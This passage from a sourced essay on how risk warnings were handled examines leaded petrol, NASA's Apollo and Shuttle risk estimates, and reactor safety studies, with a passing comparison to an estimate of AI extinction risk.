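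E. W. Webb, also of the Ethyl Corporation, answered that the company had asked the federal Bureau of Mines and Columbia University to run tests. But Rosner and Markowitz found that the Bureau's contract required it to submit papers to the company for "comment, criticism, and approval" before publishing them.

Grace Burnham directed the Workers' Health Bureau, which campaigned for safer workplaces. After adding up the cases speakers had mentioned that morning, she told Howard that his discovery was "not a gift of God when those 11 men were killed" and 149 people poisoned. She also objected to treating the absence of complaints as evidence of safety. Tens of thousands of people were handling leaded petrol, and she had heard of only 30 being medically examined. She wanted the government to investigate with public money, report to a conference with workers' representatives, and keep the product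 off sale until somebody proved it safe.

Most of those present wanted an investigation, but they disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. New York State's health commissioner proposed that sales stop until a committee reported. Pennsylvania's head of industrial hygiene objected that if nobody sold the fuel, the committee would have nobody to study. Henderson replied that the proposal would still let the makers supply garages for a large experiment. Webb said the company had already stopped sales voluntarily and resented the "implied threat". Howard was inclined to agree that sales should stay suspended, but said he would "object most strenuously to this conference taking such action".

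The conference settled on a resolution that praised the company's decision to suspend sales "temporarily" and adopted Burnham's demand for public money. It had no power to do more, because no federal law let the Surgeon General restrict such a product. Henderson noted that the government would have had that power if petrol were a food.

### The committee of seven

Cumming appointed seven experts in medicine, public health and chemistry, including Edsall, and they had about seven months for the work. The results are in the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). In October and November 1925 a government team examined 252 men, most in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some people had been using leaded petrol for about two years. The team looked for symptoms, lead in the men's faeces and "stippled" red blood cells, which can be a sign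 that the body has absorbed lead. One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number, so that the other examiners would not know whether the man used leaded petrol.

| Men examined | Number | Signs of absorbed lead |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | Stippled cells in 12 per cent |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | Stippled cells in 12 per cent |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | Stippled cells in about 24 per cent |
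| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | Stippled cells in about 46 per cent |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | Stippled cells in over 90 per cent |

The team found no definite case of poisoning from leaded petrol. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" it, provided that states regulated its distribution and use. A second conference adopted the report unanimously, and leaded petrol went back on sale.

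The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time, and that widespread use might create a greater hazard. It wrote that even the slight storage of lead it had found might eventually cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It therefore asked Congress to pay for further research and wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

There were other reasons for caution. Leaded petrol had never made up more than 5 per cent of sales in either city, so if every car used it, the exhaust could put about twenty times as much lead into the air. Both groups of drivers breathed the same city's air, so comparing them could not reveal harm from lead in the street. The team also examined only adult men, and children later proved especially vulnerable.

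Given what it knew, the committee could reasonably allow sales with conditions. The larger failure was that nobody carried out the follow-up it had asked for. Kovarik writes that independent research stalled for forty years. In January 1959, when the industry wanted to raise the maximum amount of tetraethyl lead per gallon by a third, another committee met to advise the US Public Health Service. Its members prepared by reading the reports of 1925 and 1926, along with other publications.

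### Kehoe's rule and the burden of proof

Kehoe had told the 1925 conference that if anyone showed an actual hazard from handling leaded petrol or breathing its exhaust, the company would stop distributing it "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such an important material "on the basis of opinions". Joseph Aub, who studied lead at Harvard, calculated that using the additive in all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead across the country every year. He thought the rule should be the opposite, and that somebody should first prove that this was not poisonous.

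Taken literally, Aub's rule is impossible to meet, because no study can prove that a substance will never harm anyone. Kehoe's rule resembles the presumption of innocence and works fairly well when the harm is quick and obvious, as it was at Bayway. But lead builds up in the body over years and causes vague complaints that have many other explanations, so only careful research could prove harm. Under Kehoe's rule, the company would lose its market if research found harm but could go on selling if nobody did the research, and the industry itself funded nearly all the research.

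Kehoe was in effect that inspector. He became the Ethyl Corporation's medical director while also running a University of Cincinnati laboratory funded by the lead industry. Kovarik quotes a Public Health Service official who found it "extremely unusual" for one small group to do all the research on a medical subject. A member of the committee of seven had also relied on a company test, in which about 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, to estimate how much lead the public would breathe. Independent researchers later found far more lead in city air than he had estimated.

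Kehoe could have done all this honestly. In 1925 he tested men from Columbus, Ohio, who had no known contact with lead, and was surprised to find lead in the samples from all ten whose results were ready. He took this to mean that lead was normal. Aub and Edsall objected that their group at Harvard rarely found lead in healthy people who had not been in contact with it. They concluded that Kehoe had either made a technical error or missed a source of lead.

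Kehoe kept to his interpretation and built a theory on it. He held that people had always had lead in their bodies, that the body excreted it about as fast as it came in, and that it did no harm below a threshold. He put that threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults, and the public's levels were far below it. Doctors used his figure to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

### Clair Patterson's measurements

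The challenge came from outside medicine, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was trying to work out the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so he needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites. His measurements kept going wrong because there was lead in the air, water, clothing and even his own hair. Once he learned to keep it out of his samples, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level.

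In 1965 Patterson wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. This undermined Kehoe's reasoning about what was normal. If everyone had been taking in lead from industry, measuring people with no special exposure could not show how much lead in the body was natural or safe.

The journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's article. He called it "an example of how wrong one can be", but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified before a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson lost research funding, and members of his university's board of visitors who worked for the oil industry pressed for his dismissal. Samples of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment later confirmed that lead levels had risen greatly since the industrial revolution.

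Patterson had removed the main reason for believing that ordinary exposure was safe. But he had measured lead, not illness, so he had not proved that leaded petrol made anyone sick. Medical researchers had to do that, and many of them studied children.

### Whether there was an alternative

Howard's argument was strongest if nothing else could prevent knock. A month before the conference, Midgley had told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, but in a 1922 paper he had written that alcohol and benzene, a liquid made from coal or oil, were already known to reduce knock. Kovarik also found a letter Howard wrote a few months after the conference, describing petrol blended with benzene as "equal or superior" to leaded petrol at preventing knock.

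The alternatives had drawbacks. Alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel, while a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of petrol in 1925. Treating all of it would have taken about 9 million gallons of tetraethyl lead or 1.2 to 2.4 billion gallons of alcohol. Benzene is poisonous, so using it would have involved a risk-risk trade-off, in which reducing one danger increases another. The companies could fairly have called lead the cheapest and most convenient option, but not the only one.

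Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, urged the chemists to look harder for an alternative to lead. She recalled that a solvent in the coating of British warplanes had killed 12 workers during the First World War. British chemists found a substitute in 1917, even though the country badly needed aircraft. One member of the committee of seven also recommended an intensive search for safer additives, but Kovarik says nobody acted on his advice.

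### The phase-out and the harm

The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall drafting it and stress the importance of advice from independent scientists. Kovarik dates the end of leaded petrol in the United States to 1986, although it was not completely banned for road vehicles until 1996. European countries had banned leaded petrol by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the Washington conference.

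The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) counts leaded petrol among the "widely accepted tragedies" it covers. The collection consists mostly of missed hazards, so it cannot show how often alarms are false. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022), a systematic review, calls the additive "a catastrophe for global health". According to the review, leaded petrol caused lower intelligence and disordered behaviour in millions of children, and early deaths from heart and kidney disease in millions of adults.

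These totals are rough. People also took in lead from paint, water pipes and food, so researchers have to estimate how much came from petrol. They also have to estimate how many early deaths it caused, since a death from heart disease caused by lead looks like any other death from heart disease. A loss of a few IQ points is just as hard to detect in one child, because nobody knows how that child would otherwise have scored. The harm shows up only when researchers compare large groups of people with different amounts of lead in their bodies, and in 1925 nobody had done that.

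## NASA from Apollo to Challenger: risk estimates dropped because they alarmed

The companies that sold leaded petrol had no measurements of the danger to the public. By most accounts, NASA did estimate the danger of flying to the Moon, but its head found the number so alarming that he stopped the work. By the 1980s, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. On 28 January 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

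### How a fault tree works

Probabilistic risk assessment means estimating the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the component failures that could lead to it. For a complicated machine, analysts often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works back to its possible causes.

Siriwardana's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a set of NASA training slides, includes a small example with a tank, a pump and some valves. The analysis goes like this:

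1. Choose the accident to study. Here it is that the system stops delivering fluid.
2. Work backwards to the failures that could cause it, down to single parts.
3. Join the failures with "or" or "and". If any one of them is enough to cause the accident, add their chances (which is accurate enough when the chances are small). If they all have to happen, multiply.
4. Give each part a chance of failing, taken from flight records, tests or expert judgement, and calculate the total.

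The fluid has to pass through the tank, the pump and two check valves, which stop it flowing backwards. It also has to pass through one of two parallel lines, each with two ordinary valves. An ordinary valve fails once in 1,000 missions and either one can block its line, so a line fails about twice in 1,000 missions. The parallel lines stop the flow only if both fail, and the chance of that is 2 in 1,000 multiplied by 2 in 1,000, or 4 in a million.

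| Failure that stops the flow | Times per million missions |
|---|---|
| Tank | 0.1 |
| Either check valve | 2 |
| Both parallel lines | 4 |
| Pump | 10 |
| Total | 16.1 |

The total is about 1 in 62,000. The separate rows are more useful to a designer because they show that the pump accounts for over 60 per cent of the risk. Halving the pump's failure rate would cut the total by almost a third, while a tank that never failed would make hardly any difference.

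The calculation can also be badly wrong because multiplying the two lines' chances of failure assumes that they fail independently. Siriwardana warns that valves of the same design, working in the same conditions, may fail for the same reason. If one line failure in 20 had a cause that also blocked the other line, both would fail about 100 times in a million missions instead of 4, and the total risk would be about seven times as high. In *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly says of the Rasmussen reactor study that fault trees were good for finding unexpected weaknesses but gave realistic odds only with enough data.

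### The Apollo estimate

The story goes that early in the Apollo programme, analysts calculated that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely was "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work.

Harry Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, repeats both quotations in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (2021). He takes them from a June 1989 article by Bell and Esch in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. That article is the earliest traceable source for the quotations, and it appeared more than 20 years after the events and three years after Challenger, when people were looking for early mistakes. NASA's 2002 guide to risk assessment introduces the story with "Legend has it" and refers only to a calculation "of some sort".

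The evidence that NASA turned away from such calculations is stronger than the evidence for why it did. IEEE Spectrum's *Lessons from NASA* (1981), published before the accident, described the agency as using engineering in place of statistics. Boyer (2018), of NASA's Johnson Space Center, writes that the agency abandoned the method because people believed the estimated risk was too high. This may have been the judgment of engineers who thought the number was wrong, an attempt by administrators to manage publicity in case the public saw it, or both.

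According to 1517's *1 in 30*, an investor's newsletter, the astronaut John Young recalled a formal analysis that put the chance of surviving later Moon missions as low as 20 per cent. He said that George Low, then NASA's second-in-command, "never let anybody see those numbers". If Young was right, NASA continued to calculate the risks but stopped showing people the results.

### Why Apollo did better than the estimate

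NASA planned ten Moon landings, cancelled three and succeeded in six of the other seven. The exception was Apollo 13, whose crew got home safely after an oxygen tank exploded. If each mission had had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least six successes in seven would have been about one in ten million. The estimate was therefore far too low for the spacecraft that flew.

The estimates were too pessimistic partly because the analysts were too cautious. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain that the methods were new and that the analysts used conservative values for the chances of failure instead of average ones. This caution compounds over many steps. Suppose a mission has 20 steps that must all work, and each works 99 per cent of the time. The mission will succeed about 82 per cent of the time. If the analysts cautiously assume 86 per cent for each step, they will calculate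 a chance of success of just under 5 per cent.

Jones has another explanation, that fear made Apollo safer. In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019), he cites an early calculation by the team of Joseph Shea, the Apollo programme manager, that 30 astronauts would die before three came back, and argues that it frightened people into obsessive care. Kleinknecht, of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, records that Apollo's engineers aimed to ensure that no single failure would kill an astronaut, and that a second failure in the same area would not prevent the crew from aborting the mission. But careful engineers might have taken these precautions without a frightening estimate.

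People also overlooked a deadly hazard despite the early estimates. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal in the Apollo 1 capsule, which contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material. Shea had earlier dismissed the danger, saying there could be no fire unless there was a spark or the astronauts brought cigarettes. Jones himself describes the culture in which anyone could challenge a design as a response to the fire, so the later missions may have improved more because of the fire than because of the calculations. The estimate was probably too pessimistic from the start, and the engineers' later work made it more so by making the missions safer, but nobody can say how much of the error came from each.

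The administrator had reason to fear publicity, because Congress might have cancelled the Moon landings over a false alarm if NASA had published the figure. But he could have kept the figure private and let the analysts go on improving it. By stopping the work, he also deprived the engineers of the analysis.

### From Apollo to the Shuttle

Jones first made his main argument in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* (2018). Apollo's success persuaded people at NASA that calculations of risk were too pessimistic and that good engineering was enough. When they designed the Shuttle without a full risk assessment, they accepted dangers that Apollo's designers had avoided. The crew sat beside the fuel tank and booster rockets instead of above them, fragile tiles protected the craft from heat, and the crew had no way to escape during launch. Jones argues that these choices led to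 the loss of Challenger and, in 2003, of Columbia, which broke up on its return after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing.

The Shuttle had no escape system, although Orr (2015) notes that its first flight carried ejection seats. The lack of one probably mattered more for Challenger than for Columbia. Challenger's crew cabin took 2 minutes and 45 seconds to reach the ocean after the breakup, which might have given an escape system time to work.

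NASA still analyzed safety using failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would happen next. This can reveal a part whose failure would kill the crew, but it doesn't calculate the whole machine's chance of failing. According to NASA's 2002 guide, combinations of common and almost harmless faults are often a greater danger than a single rare disaster, and analysts need a method such as a fault tree to find those combinations.

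### 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, collected risk estimates from people at different levels of the programme. The table also includes a contractor's earlier finding about the boosters, which Jones reports.

| Who made the estimate | What might fail | Chance per flight |
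|---|---|---|
| NASA management | Whole Shuttle | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers | Whole Shuttle | Roughly 1 in 100 |
| NASA management | Main engines | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | Main engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | Main engines | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer | Main engines | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Contractor | Solid-fuel boosters | About 1 in 40 |

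Feynman pointed out that at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. This was hard to believe because a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for a mature design and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. NASA officials answered that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

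Challenger's last launch was the Shuttle programme's 25th flight. At the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of disaster per flight, the chance of 25 safe flights is 0.99 to the power of 25, or about 78 per cent, which leaves a 22 per cent chance of at least one loss. At management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of a loss is about 0.025 per cent, or 1 in 4,000. A loss was therefore almost 900 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on management's, though a single accident doesn't prove the engineers right.

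The Shuttle program ended with 2 orbiters lost in 135 flights, about 1 in 68. If management's risk estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

The engineers were also too optimistic, at least about the early flights. collectSPACE reports that NASA analysts, looking back over the programme with 30 years of experience, put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. On those figures, NASA had about a 7 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last without losing a Shuttle.

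Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* why formal assessments tend to be too optimistic about new rockets. Analysts usually model a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have exposed its early faults, but the first crews fly before then. A gloomy estimate like Apollo's is therefore a poor reason to think risk analysts exaggerate.

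Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers might have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they might have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they had almost no communication with their own engineers. The second explanation seems possible, since Jones reports that after the accident NASA's chief engineer still put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, "based on engineering judgment".

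### Whether missing analysis caused the accident

The immediate cause was the failure of a rubber O-ring, a seal in one of the Shuttle's booster joints. Hot gas escaped past it and reached the fuel tank. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had discussed problems with the joints for years. The night before the launch, they warned that cold weather could stiffen the rubber, but company executives and NASA managers rejected a delay, according to NASA's *The Challenger Accident*.

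By then the managers had grown used to damaged seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* how NASA accepted the damage the first time, flew safely, found more damage and accepted that too. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because hot gas had burned a seal to only a third of the depth at which one had failed in a test. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to burn at all. A bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

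Vaughan concluded that the managers' conformity to the rules led to the disaster. Jones adds that the rules may have been at fault. He notes that under the launch procedure, engineers could not stop a flight by raising concerns alone and had to produce quantitative data. As with Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, the burden of proof lay on those who saw danger. NASA had neglected the risk calculations that might have helped them meet that burden.

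These organisational causes make it hard to accept Jones's claim that the Apollo decision was the "ultimate cause" of the Shuttle losses, and his own evidence also raises doubts about it. The designers left out escape systems to save weight and money when the Shuttle had weak political support, and they might have done so even with a frightening estimate in front of them. NASA also had some risk estimates before the Challenger accident, because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium, and analysts had to assess the risk of an accident. When the contractor found that boosters failed about once in 40 launches, its NASA sponsor decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. An Air Force review found "no quantitative justification at all" for this.

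NASA's managers could therefore ignore a risk estimate as well as work without one. Jones is right that they lost a valuable tool, but calculating the risk again would not have been enough while the people who disliked the result could change it.

### What designers can do with an alarming estimate

The contractor had also found that the boosters were the greatest source of risk, and a booster failure destroyed Challenger. A manager who took the finding seriously would have had a reason to spend money on the boosters first, and perhaps to treat the damaged seals as urgent, even though no analyst could have predicted the date or which seal would fail.

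This supports the risk analysts' reply to people who think frightening estimates only do harm. Designers can use an alarming estimate to decide where to spend their effort, but not if it is hidden from them. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main sources. It fell substantially only after the accidents made those sources obvious, and by the end of the programme it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

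A single total is much less useful for deciding what to fix. Apollo's engineers could learn from "less than 5 percent" that they had a problem, but not whether to work on the engines or the oxygen supply. A 1960s NASA paper on the Saturn I rocket describes a more helpful calculation, made before the first launch, in which the mechanical parts of the first stage scored well but the electrical parts did not. Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is also a single total. It may be a reason to worry, but to act on it, an engineer would need to know which failures make up the 10 per cent.

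## Nuclear power: a technology that fear did slow

NASA's managers stopped people from calculating an alarming risk, but the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had scientists estimate the damage from a reactor accident and then hid the result from the public. The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

Nuclear power is the best historical example for people who say that warnings do harm. Coal-fired power stations emit deadly air pollution whenever they run, while reactors emit hardly any and rarely have serious accidents. Democracies built reactors quickly until the mid-1980s, then almost stopped and kept burning coal and gas instead. If exaggerated fear was the reason, it may have caused millions of early deaths.

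### Two worst-case studies

In 1957 Congress was preparing to insure the owners of nuclear power plants, because private insurers would cover only $60 million of the damage from an accident. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the Atomic Energy Commission how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a report known as WASH-740. In their worst case, an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage to property outside the plant.

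They could not say how likely a major accident was, because few reactors had run for long. Walker (1992) recounts in *Containing the Atom* that their educated guess was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. At those odds, a country with 100 reactors would expect a major accident about once every 1,000 years at the high end of the range and once every 10 million years at the low end.

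In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study, since Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the insurance. Some officials expected better figures because engineers had added safety features, but reactors had also grown. The 1957 study had assumed a plant of 100 to 200 megawatts, while the update assumed one of 1,000 megawatts, which would hold far more radioactive material. The scientists found that if the core melted, the safety systems failed and the containment building had a large hole in it, the accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the other worst-case figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

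Brookhaven declined to estimate a probability, so the AEC hired another contractor, the Planning Research Corporation. From 1,500 reactor-years of experience without a catastrophe (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), the firm was 95 per cent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. That limit is alarmingly high mainly because there was so little data. If the chance had been 1 in 500, reactors would still have had a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe, so the record could not support a lower limit at the same confidence.

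### Why the AEC withheld the update

The new figures put the AEC in an awkward position. Opponents of nuclear power, especially the coal lobby, would certainly quote them. But if the scientists assumed that the safety systems worked, the damage outside the plant would be so small that the industry would hardly seem to need government insurance.

Industry representatives who saw the drafts asked the AEC not to publish them. John Palfrey, one of the five commissioners, at first wanted to publish. He pointed out that the AEC was treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies to bear. He later gave way. In a two-page letter to the Joint Committee in June 1965, the AEC said, without giving figures, that major accidents had become less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had shown.

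That summer David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a planned reactor in California, asked Palfrey for the report. Palfrey told him that "no new report is in existence or contemplated", although the drafts existed. Pesonen then published an article accusing the AEC of suppressing them.

Walker, a historian who worked for the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory duties, thinks the AEC's fear of publicity was understandable. The estimates were rough, and withholding them did not deprive engineers of any vital discovery. But he calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised", because many people already knew about the study and the AEC had consulted the industry while misleading everyone else.

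The AEC released the update in 1973, after a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue. By then the secrecy had given critics a second grievance. The Spectator (1978) describes Daniel Ford, a young economist who had favoured nuclear power and was impatient with emotional arguments against it. In 1971 he heard rumours about Brookhaven's work and was intrigued that the AEC seemed to be ignoring or even suppressing its own scientists' warnings.

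Nobody can say how much of the public's distrust came from the secrecy. The published 1957 figures also added to it, and according to Time magazine they had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument had. The AEC had lost an important environmental court case, and opponents accused it of silencing one of its own staff at a safety hearing. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

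### What the Rasmussen study added

The worst-case figures described a hazard, but without good probabilities they could not show the size of the risk. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that one senior official hoped Rasmussen's study would "bury WASH-740".

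Rasmussen's team combined fault trees, the method NASA had neglected, with event trees. An event tree starts with a single failure and follows what happens next, depending on whether each safety system works. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the core will overheat in this way once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team made this calculation for many sequences of failures and estimated how much radioactive material each would release and how many people it would harm.

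In May 1973, before doing much of this work, Rasmussen told the commissioners that the chance of a meltdown with serious effects on health was about one in a million. The draft study of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, but found that most such accidents would do far less harm than WASH-740 had suggested. The main danger came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, whereas regulators had concentrated on large, dramatic failures.

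The NRC published the final version in October 1975 and promoted it confidently. In its press release, it said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a person living near one had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

Reviewers objected mainly to this confidence. A group from the American Physical Society had already examined the draft. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety*, the group had no confidence in the absolute probabilities and expected more cancers and contaminated land than the draft predicted. The NRC then appointed its own reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too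 low, but they were sure that he had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of measuring failures with a common cause.

The same criticism came from people who thought reactors were safer than Rasmussen did. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a contractor's report drawing on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that his average estimate was probably 12 times too high and his range of uncertainty 13 times too narrow.

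Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement that followed their advice (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer regarded the overall estimate of risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water because of faulty equipment and operators' mistakes, and part of its core melted. Rasmussen's study had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important dangers. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. In 1975, the American Physical Society's group had recommended better-designed controls and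 more training on simulators.

The accident made Rasmussen's estimate look optimistic, although a single accident is weak evidence about how often accidents happen. At his probability of 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a core melt about every 170 years. The United States had a partial one 22 years after its first full-scale plant opened.

His view that many meltdowns would do little harm held up better. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that residents near Three Mile Island received an average dose of 1.7 millirem, less than people receive from natural sources in two days. The NRC found no injuries.

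Both sides could therefore claim that the accident supported them, because it showed that a meltdown could happen and that it need not kill anyone. The most useful warnings concerned dull matters such as control panels and operator training. If regulators had acted on those warnings, they might have prevented the accident that did so much to frighten the public.

### How many people slower construction harmed

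In 2013 Kharecha and Hansen, two climate scientists, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. Their main assumption was that fossil fuels, overwhelmingly coal, would otherwise have supplied the electricity that reactors produced. They calculated how many people those fuels would have killed and subtracted the deaths that nuclear power caused, which were at least hundreds of times fewer. They warned that their death rates came from Europe and probably understated the harm in poorer countries, where power stations are dirtier.

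This figure is the benefit of the reactors that people built. To find the cost of the missing ones, somebody has to estimate how many there would have been. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper, made the attempt for the years after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union:

1. They compared the growth in operating reactors before and after 1986 in 34 countries, and found that each country added 0.301 fewer per year after the accident.
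2. They multiplied this by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives about 389 missing plants, nearly all of them in democracies.
3. They used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to measure how much the air over the nearest city cleared when a nuclear plant opened. They converted the change into life expectancy and estimated that an average plant would save about 816,000 years of life.
4. They multiplied the two results and concluded that the slowdown had cost democracies about 318 million years of life.

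The main assumption is that without Chernobyl, countries would have kept adding reactors at the earlier rate for nearly four decades. When the researchers allow for national income, the yearly shortfall more than doubles, which would imply about 880 missing plants. But their first step counts reactors while their third measures whole plants, and many plants have two or more reactors. If the average were two, the estimated loss of life would be about half as large.

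The result also fits poorly with Kharecha and Hansen's. If each death from air pollution shortens a life by ten years, their 1.8 million deaths come to 18 million years of life, for a similar period and number of reactors. Makarin and colleagues' figure is almost 18 times as large. They say that readers should not take it literally, and that they could not quantify the accidents avoided by building fewer reactors. Even the smaller estimate implies a heavy loss of life if a country burns coal when it could have built a reactor.

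Poberejsky and Gex blame Three Mile Island instead. They combined data from other countries to model a United States without the accident, and concluded that the country could have had 200 more reactors. They estimate that a larger nuclear industry would have prevented 2.3 million early deaths, but this estimate depends on the bold assumption that reactors would also have become about three times as powerful.

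### What slowed construction

Warnings are to blame for these deaths only to the extent that they slowed construction. In the United States, the industry was in trouble before either accident, and about 40 per cent of reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than the industry had expected, and inexperienced builders ran far over budget. In Washington State, a public utility tried to build five plants on three sites to three different designs, and its bond default was one of the largest municipal defaults in American history.

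The accident made matters much worse. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before 1979. These cancellations cast doubt on how much of the American slowdown Makarin and colleagues can attribute to Chernobyl. Reactors take years to build, so the number in operation could keep rising long after utilities stopped ordering new ones. Some of the reactors that failed to open after 1986 were ones utilities had cancelled years earlier. The two studies also probably count many of the same missing reactors, so it would be wrong to add their American totals together.

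Nuclear plants were expensive partly because of fear. Regulators sometimes changed their requirements while a plant was under construction, so builders had to redo work. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. That suggests that local opposition raised the price. But some of the added cost paid for safety improvements.

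Competing industries also exploited the fear. After Chernobyl, campaign contributions from American fossil-fuel companies rose by about 40 per cent relative to those of other firms, although this estimate is only marginally significant. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, MPs sponsored by mining unions gave more speeches against nuclear power after the accident, but did not talk more about health or clean water. Makarin and colleagues take this as a sign that these MPs cared more about miners' jobs than about public safety. The evidence does not establish how many reactors the lobbying stopped.

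Germany is a clearer case of fear slowing nuclear power, because its reactors were already built and construction costs were no longer an issue. Three days after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the government cancelled plans to let its reactors run for longer. Within three months, before any scientific inquiry had reported, it promised to close them all by 2022. Makarin and colleagues cite a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who found that power companies burned more fossil fuel after the first closures and estimated the cost to society at three to eight billion euros a year.

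Fear clearly slowed nuclear power, but most of that fear followed accidents. Worst-case studies such as Brookhaven's WASH-740 prepared people to believe the worst when an accident happened. Nobody has measured how many reactors would exist if Brookhaven had never published a worst-case estimate.

### Comparing a danger with its alternatives

Closing a reactor removes the chance of a meltdown there, but if a coal-fired station replaces it, more people breathe smoke. This is a risk-risk trade-off, and a risk analyst therefore asks whether the reactor is more dangerous than whatever people would use instead.

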